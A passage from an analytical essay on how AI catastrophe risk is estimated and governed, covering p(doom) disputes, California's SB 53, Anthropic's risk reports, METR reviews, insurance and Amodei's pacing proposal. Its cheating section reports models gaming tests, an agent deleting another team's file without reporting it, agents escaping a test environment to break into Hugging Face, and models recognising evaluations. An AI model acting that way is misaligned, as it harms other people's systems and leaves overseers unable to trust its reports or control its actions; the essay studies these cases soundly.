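Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. Forecasters can persuade a sceptic by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that deaths from existing AI are too few to show a trend, and would in any case reflect today's technology rather than the kind people fear.

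Forecasters can also reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say no one has such a theory of technological progress and how it is governed. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

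Track records cannot settle whether a risk is 1% or 0.01%, though a good one might give some reason to trust a forecaster's intuition. If one forecaster always gave the true probability of an event, and another knew it too but never gave less than 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the first would outscore the second under a standard scoring rule.

This argument is weaker against large exaggerations. The number of forecasts needed to detect exaggeration falls with the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster will give, so several hundred would be enough to detect it in someone who never went below 20%. But that forecaster might be accurate about elections and exaggerate only about AI, in which case no number of election forecasts would reveal the exaggeration.

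Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk tend to be too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason.

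In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of confidence that changes with the evidence. This seems unfair, since they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and complain only that there is very little evidence for estimating these particular ones. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold people to account for their predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about progress, where events happen often enough to score forecasts, but they do not think that skill at predicting next year's benchmark results carries over to predicting extinction.

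Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but as a reader rightly commented on their essay, they can't know that if nobody can estimate the danger. They anticipate this objection by arguing that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a political principle. Someone who favours precaution would put the burden on the companies instead, and poor forecasts do not show who is right.

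In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Georgetown think tank CSET, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to express risk that shows how much is unknown. Suppose you have seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. Lohn calls the share of sides you know have a star, 1 in 6, your Belief, and the share that could have one, 4 in 6, the Plausibility. A single estimate of 1 in 3, based only on the sides you have seen, would not show that the other three are unknown.

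Two experts can both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% while having very different amounts of evidence. One might assign 0.25 to the evidence for catastrophe and 0.75 to the evidence against it. The other might assign 0.001 for and 0.003 against, leaving 0.996 for what they don't know. Both can arrive at 25% because the evidence divides one to three in each case. A minister should treat them very differently, because the first expert knows a good deal and thinks catastrophe unlikely, while the second knows almost nothing.

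Lohn's proposal partly supports each side of the older dispute. Beck complained that numbers conceal what nobody knows, and a single p(doom) does this. But Lohn's remedy is more arithmetic, which an official can write down, compare and act on, as Dean would expect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly responds to the lack of historical data on AI by recommending that analysts build scenarios and estimate how likely each one is. Working out how a hazard could lead to harm can show engineers where to intervene, even if the final likelihood remains a guess.

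### Calling for a halt without a number

Some people who want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, do not start from a probability. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states a consequence without giving its odds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt the race. It quotes numbers, such as 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as signs that experts take the threat seriously. Alongside them it cites a 2023 statement on extinction that contains no figure.

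This resembles Beck's remark that any probability is too large when one accident means annihilation. It still relies on probability, because "everyone dies" is a very confident forecast of what would follow. But a decision to halt may not require a precise figure. Suppose that halting would cost 1 trillion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe whose harm people value at 1,000 trillion. Halting is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and a campaigner's 50% would all justify halting.

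If halting costs 10 trillion, the threshold rises to 1%, and the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates fall on opposite sides of it. If extinction is treated as an unlimited loss, the threshold drops to zero, and any estimate above zero justifies halting. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The example also assumes that a halt works. A halt that one country ignored, or that left careless developers ahead of careful ones, could cost the 1 trillion without preventing extinction.

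### What sociologists have made of it

Little scholarship applies either side of the dispute to AI catastrophe, and most of it uses Beck. Baş (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human and Society*, draws on risk society theory to discuss how a technology that people made affects them and their society in turn. Saponaro (2026), in *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor*, also applies Beck to AI, but writes about bias, discrimination and cultural dominance. These harms are poor examples of incalculable hazards because researchers can look for them in systems already in use. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) is closer to Beck's main argument because it asks whether regulators who sort AI systems by risk can calculate the harm at all.

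Work on AI catastrophe in the terms of Dean or O'Malley is harder to find, although several authors ask similar questions. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) studies how stories about AI risk limit what governments consider doing. It uses the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries (pictures of the future that people build into institutions) rather than governmentality. Belsunces's *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists Ericson and Doyle's study of terrorism insurance among its references. Katzenstein's *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the relation between risk and uncertainty.

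Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, review the hidden assumptions in writing about existential risk from AI. According to a summary by Human-IST (2026), a research group at the University of Fribourg, they found that many authors describe AI in human terms and some credit it with consciousness. This finding is useful for checking the reasoning behind an estimate, but it does not show that the estimates are too high, because a system could do enormous damage without being conscious. The sociologist Volker Schmidt takes the experts' warnings more literally. If they are right, Schmidt says in KeAi's *Taming AI with morals?* (2025), there is little reason to expect politics or ethics to contain the danger, much as Beck might have written about nuclear reactors.

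### Whether anything depends on the number

In September 2026 the figures reached people unfamiliar with the term p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

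Beck complained that reactor studies used a very small number to make a hazard acceptable. That complaint does not fit this case, in which a developer's own researcher gave a large number and denied having control. Beck's defenders could answer that people get used to large numbers as well. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited her p(doom) of 15% as evidence that she was an optimist.

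The public reaction would probably have been much the same if Hubinger had said 5% or 20%. Axios observes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety alarm. The personal estimates in circulation also refer to different things. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites about 50% from the researcher Geoffrey Irving, with no date attached, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure covers only the next three years and assumes that governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. A senator who wants to ban superintelligence can cite any of these estimates despite their differences.

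Dean and O'Malley argue that people make a danger calculable in order to manage it, so they would expect the numbers to do more than raise alarm. The Delphi study has this purpose, since Saeri and colleagues rank the 24 risks and ask who should deal with each. Their experts assign the most responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Like triage, such a ranking could guide a budget without exact probabilities. However, the five most severe risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so the ranking gives officials little reason to prioritize one over another.

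The study also comes closest to tying a decision to a particular number. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and would probably require action. MIT Sloan, where some of the team work, announced that the risks were far above standard thresholds. These statements describe what a framework might demand, not a decision that any regulator has based on the results. In a footnote, the researchers say that their percentages summarise expert belief, that 10% is not an objective threshold, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. If a regulator licensed AI systems by that threshold, whoever wrote the questionnaire would have considerable influence over which systems companies could build.

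## 2023 to 2026: how AI catastrophe is governed

California's legislators defined catastrophic risk from AI without using a percentage, so they did not have to rely on anyone's questionnaire. Other institutions have also had to act without an agreed probability. Anthropic rates the risk from its own models in words, testers count how often models cheat, insurers exclude AI from some policies, and Amodei wants a delay before new models help to build their successors. As Dean would expect, each of these practices puts the danger into a form that people can act on. They differ in whether that form needs a probability and in how much of the loss anyone has agreed to bear.

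### Fifty people or a billion dollars

*California SB 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers frontier models, the largest and most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving someone expert help with a biological weapon, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

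The definition contains no probability. Legislators relied on "foreseeable", the test judges applied to the fire in Sydney Harbour. The result is O'Malley's government by uncertainty in nearly its nineteenth-century form. A developer has to consider what a competent person would expect a model to do. The word "material" lets the developer ignore trivial dangers, but nobody has to work out whether the chance of harm is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The harbour cases show the weakness of this approach, since the same fire led to opposite results. An AI developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen an unprecedented disaster, and the argument would be most convincing for the kind of disaster that worried Beck.

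Legislators also had to decide how many casualties make a catastrophe. In an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly, the threshold was more than 100 people dead or seriously injured. It was later lowered to more than 50, though nobody had found in the meantime that AI was twice as dangerous. A constructionist can fairly cite this as a case of people shaping a risk by choosing which harm to count, but the injuries are just as real whichever definition is used.

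Under the single-incident rule, a hundred separate accidents costing $20 million each would not count as a catastrophe, even though they would do $2 billion of damage, while one accident costing $1.1 billion would. Beck argued in 2006 that global risks escape control because they accumulate, but this definition leaves out harm that accumulates slowly. It also has no upper limit, so an accident that injures 51 people and the extinction of humanity fall into the same legal category.

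SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not limit the losses from a catastrophe or pay for them. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage at which a catastrophe begins. The law mainly gives officials a way to check companies' methods of managing risk, which is close to what Dean meant by reflexive government.

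European officials came closer to asking for a probability. The EU's AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", a category that includes large-scale harm from losing control of a model. But they can give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for severity, or as ranges of percentages and euros.

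The companies also write the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, mostly by describing what a model would have to be able to do. The code therefore nominally requires a probability but accepts a ranking instead. This meets Dean's low standard for "a calculable form" but would pose little challenge to Beck's argument.

### What Anthropic means by "low"

Anthropic has had a policy since September 2023 of strengthening its safeguards as its models become more capable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible duties under that policy. They assessed the danger that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions and so contribute to a catastrophe, and called this danger "very low, but not fully negligible".

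Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three threats the report covers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but acknowledged that the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

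The argument behind the rating consists of claims, each with a likelihood stated in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four claims support this conclusion. Anthropic considers such a flaw "unlikely" given either its experience with earlier models or its assessment of the current ones, and "somewhat unlikely" given either its experiments with deliberately bad training or a review of the training it actually used.

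It is hard to tell how two judgments of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" add up to "very unlikely". Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and that each is the probability someone starting at 50% would reach from one body of evidence alone. If the four bodies of evidence are independent, their odds multiply: 20/80 × 20/80 × 35/65 × 35/65 is about 0.018, or a probability of 1.8%. If they mostly repeat one another, the probability stays close to 20%. They probably overlap a good deal, because a model that could fool this year's tests might also have fooled last year's. Readers who see only the verbal ratings cannot tell how much the conclusion depends on this overlap.

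This resembles case management more than any of Dean's other three kinds of risk. Anthropic's staff have far more material than the bus driver's nurse, some of it quantitative, but they also end by judging one case on a verbal scale.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has given several second opinions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment as "low", but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods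 would detect a higher risk.

Those two judgements are compatible. In the terms of Lohn's die, the reviewers saw few sides with a star, but there were many sides they could not see. A rating of "low" conveys only the first fact. A company director who knows only the rating might cut the safety budget, while one who also knows how limited the evidence is might pay for more tests.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That reason will stop applying as models improve. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was also low for the models of 15 July, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The bus driver's heart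 changes slowly enough for last year's file to be useful, but a file on the summer's models may be of little use in assessing the winter's.

Outside review does not guarantee independence either. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication but did not, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR had much more access to unpublished data, although Anthropic could still redact what was not public. In both reviews, METR mostly examined Anthropic's case for its models rather than the models themselves. This is another example of reflexive government, with a non-profit in the role that a ministry has in Dean's account.

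A numerical threshold would make it easier to say that a company had failed. In civil aviation, regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such a figure by testing parts whose failures are frequent enough to count. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered similar thresholds for AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Such a threshold might limit, for example, how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

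Koessler and colleagues preferred such thresholds in principle but thought them too hard to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and then base their decisions mainly on those. This is sensible, because a tester can check whether a model completes a task. But the dispute over the early warning threshold shows that informed people can disagree about capabilities too. Someone also still has to decide how much danger goes with each capability, which requires a guess about probability.

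### How often models cheat

Unlike the risk reports, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives results to one decimal place. It includes a cheating rate for each of 20 models, which is the share of test runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the worst result as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and filed no report.

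Gray Swan lists this test under loss of control, which it classes as a catastrophic risk. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from cheating would require multiplying the cheating rate by the chance that an act of cheating ends in disaster, which nobody has measured. The results therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is a tenth as likely as Gemini 4 Neon to cause a catastrophe, even though it cheated a tenth as often.

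Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and cheats on 0.8% of them, or about 2.9 million times a year. If one in a billion of these acts leads to a catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 0.3%. If one in a trillion does, the yearly chance is about 1 in 340,000. The test measures the cheating rate, which matters less here than the chance that a given act leads to catastrophe. Raising the cheating rate from 0.8% to 8.0% multiplies either result by ten, but the choice between a billion and a trillion changes the result by a factor of a thousand.

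More testing of the same kind will not help much. If testers watch a model complete 1,000 tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would produce a clean record about 5% of the time. The test excludes only higher rates, which nobody believed in. At a million tasks a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3,000 catastrophes a day.

Small and large misconduct may also have different causes. One model might delete the wrong file through carelessness. Another might avoid petty cheating because it had detected that it was being tested, and would score better while being more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its own assessment that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

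Still, the cheating rates are some evidence about worse behaviour. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) states the case for taking them seriously. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Gray Swan's results, mentions two reasons to agree. First, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Second, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. They were cheating on a test, as in Gray Swan's scenarios, but did far more harm.

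Cheating is therefore best understood as a risk factor, like the bus driver's blood pressure. It makes sense to worry more about a model that cheats more. But nobody can follow models and count the catastrophes the way researchers followed patients and counted heart attacks.

Even the cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successes. When the researchers listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reads the transcripts can miss cases.

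Incidents outside the test environment raise Knight's problem of choosing a class of similar cases. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines an evaluation in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Testers had enabled internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

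The company had meanwhile been searching its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Staff later found a fourth case and widened the search to some 481 million transcripts of all kinds. They found no others as serious, which puts the rate at one per 120 million. Each rate is correct for its own class of transcripts, but there is no obvious way to choose between them when predicting how a model will behave next year in a job that nobody has yet given it.

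An engineer can use public complaints to find out what goes wrong with AI agents, but not how often, because the complaints don't include the total number of uses. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports from users who say their AI agents misbehaved. An AI classifier graded 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a session in which nothing went wrong.

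### Who would pay

None of these ratings or rates would compensate anybody. Amodei wants the courts to keep their present role, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks AI companies should pay for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with safety legislation should not excuse them. But a company can pay only what it has, so after a large enough accident the victims would depend on an insurer or the state.

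Insurers at first covered harm from AI without naming it, as they had done with terrorism before 2001. An ordinary liability policy that does not mention AI may well pay for harm that AI causes. Some insurers have since tried to exclude such harm. Since January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which produced the terrorism tariff of 2005, has offered insurers optional wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG had no immediate plans to use its own.

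An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. If ten thousand insured firms rely on the same model, a single fault can reach all of them, as a fire can spread through a terrace of houses. Pooling firms from different trades and countries doesn't remove that risk.

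Specialist insurers sell cover for narrower failures. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's began backing policies from the startup Armilla that pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at first. One example was a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Wrong answers are frequent and each costs little, so the insurer can count them, and error rates from tests give it the data it needs. Like a catastrophe bond, the policy pays up to a fixed sum, and the customer or its victims bear the rest of the loss.

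The insurance cover available is small compared with the catastrophes people fear. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the minimum damage in SB 53's definition, and 0.3% of the $100 billion that counted as a catastrophe in the Delphi study.

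One answer would be to make AI developers insure one another, as the Price–Anderson Act requires of American reactor owners. But that scheme spreads a loss over 95 reactors, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. These companies also use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so whatever ruined one might soon ruin another.

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposed a government scheme to cover losses that private insurers could not. Every developer would have to join and pay a fee that reflected its risk. The fee addresses the main objection to federal terrorism insurance, which was that it was free. To set the fee, officials would survey experts, including the developers, and use a scoring method designed to reward honest answers.

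This scheme would use estimates of AI catastrophe to set the fee, and it would soon show how widely they differ. For the same promised payment, the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's small collaboration would set a fee about 167 times as high as the sceptics would. A government could pick a figure in between, as insurers did for terrorism, and the fee would still give developers a reason to be careful. In the case of extinction, the government could never pay the claim, so the scheme would have the form of insurance but work only as a tax on danger.

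The exclusions support Beck better than the reactors did, because some insurers have tried to withdraw from a hazard they used to cover. They object to losses that arrive together and exceed their capital, rather than to AI as incalculable in general, since other insurers sell cover against bad chatbots. This supports the claim that no private institution will bear the largest losses, but it does not settle the question of probability.

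### Making new models wait

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements, including risk assessments, evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the access of employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a model significantly more capable than its predecessors could not help build better models for its first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

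This is precaution in the limited, revisable form that Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe recommended. A jump in capability would be enough to trigger the wait, so nobody would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe first. Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers can change the odds. This is a sound objection to quoting a single p(doom), but not to estimating how the odds vary with what developers do. If anything, someone choosing between waiting 60 days and waiting 600 needs such estimates more.

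The evidence for acting is stronger than a suspicion but weaker than the vets' evidence from sick cows. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that AI cannot yet build its successors without human help, but that Amodei thinks it may soon be able to. It also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Officials can therefore observe that AI has begun to help build its successors, but not that this leads to a loss of control.

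A waiting period is supposed to give people time to find faults before a model's work becomes part of the next model. It does not limit the loss, and whether it helps people find faults depends on how they use the time. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. The Straits Times describes a voluntary wait of 14 days and a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Amodei says no incident had prompted. During the delay, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems, which is a real benefit, though the number is unsettling.

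Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A wait of 14 days would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain, since they come from a simulated future and not from experience. Simulating the future in this way is enactment in Collier's sense, and it is useful for comparing one wait with another.

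Lifland welcomes the idea of waiting but thinks these periods are much too short, and would rather pause AI research while seeking an agreement with China. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop, whereas Amodei's offer amounts to slowing down to 85. The comparison works because the driver can decide to stop without knowing the probability of going over the edge. But it leaves out Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state would continue if others stopped. That fear may be exaggerated, but a precautionary argument has to count the dangers of both courses to avoid repeating the problem Ewald described with his demon.

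Others object to who is making the proposal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his reasoning that assessments and audits cost much the same whatever a company's size, so a large company with one family of models can afford them, while the many firms that make small custom models cannot. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

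Sacks has a good point about audits if Congress applies them to everyone, but his objection is weak against the waiting period, which would bind only models that go significantly beyond existing ones. Few small firms build those. A leading company could gain in another way, because a rule that slows everyone down may preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's conclusion differs from Sacks's. He wants regulation but does not trust the industry to write it.

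The terrorism hearings raised the same difficulty. The insurers had a stake in what they said about nuclear and biological weapons, yet the Government Accountability Office later agreed with them. An interested party can be right, but its interest justifies asking for evidence from someone else. For AI, that evidence usually comes from METR, which has to rely on the companies for access.

Amodei would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure that avoids arbitrary and secretive judgements. Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, given the state of the science. That doubt seems right. A fixed 60-day wait is attractive partly because its end date is set in advance, but officials would still have to judge which models count as significantly more capable and when to extend the wait.

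### Where Dean's and O'Malley's categories fit

The table matches each practice with the closest of Dean's kinds of risk or O'Malley's techniques, and with the sense of "incalculable" it most directly concerns.

| Practice | Closest kind of risk or technique | Sense of "incalculable" |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's definition | Reasonable foresight | No usable probability, and no upper limit to the loss |
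| EU code of practice | Case management, since a ranking in words is enough | No usable probability |
| Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews | Case management | No usable probability |
| Cheating rates | Epidemiological and clinical risk | No usable probability for the catastrophe, only for minor misconduct |
| AI exclusions and capped policies | Insurance risk | No institution willing to bear the whole loss |
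| Amodei's waiting period | Precaution | No usable probability |

Some of these matches are forced, especially the one with case management. The bus driver is one person with one history, whereas a model runs as many copies at once, so it is both an individual and a population. When Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, one could say that testers had examined one patient 43 times or that 9 of 43 patients were ill. On the first reading, the result reflects a disposition that every copy shares, while on the second it is a rate that an official might try to reduce.

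Developers can also test a model in ways that no nurse can test a patient, by returning it to the same situation a thousand times and changing one sentence in its instructions, as Kouremetis did. Castel's psychiatrists never found out what a confined patient would have done if free. A developer can get closer to an answer for a model by simulating that freedom, provided that the model does not detect the simulation. Case management could therefore become more scientific for AI than it ever was for people, but it would still have no rate of catastrophes to work from.

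Anthropic's search for incidents resembles GAMIN, the French system for examining infants. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, and a second stage reviewed those for signs of real harm. In France, a social worker carried out the second stage, whereas Claude did it here, reviewing transcripts from other versions of itself. Castel worried about GAMIN, but he did not consider a system in which the reviewer might have the same fault as the subject under review.
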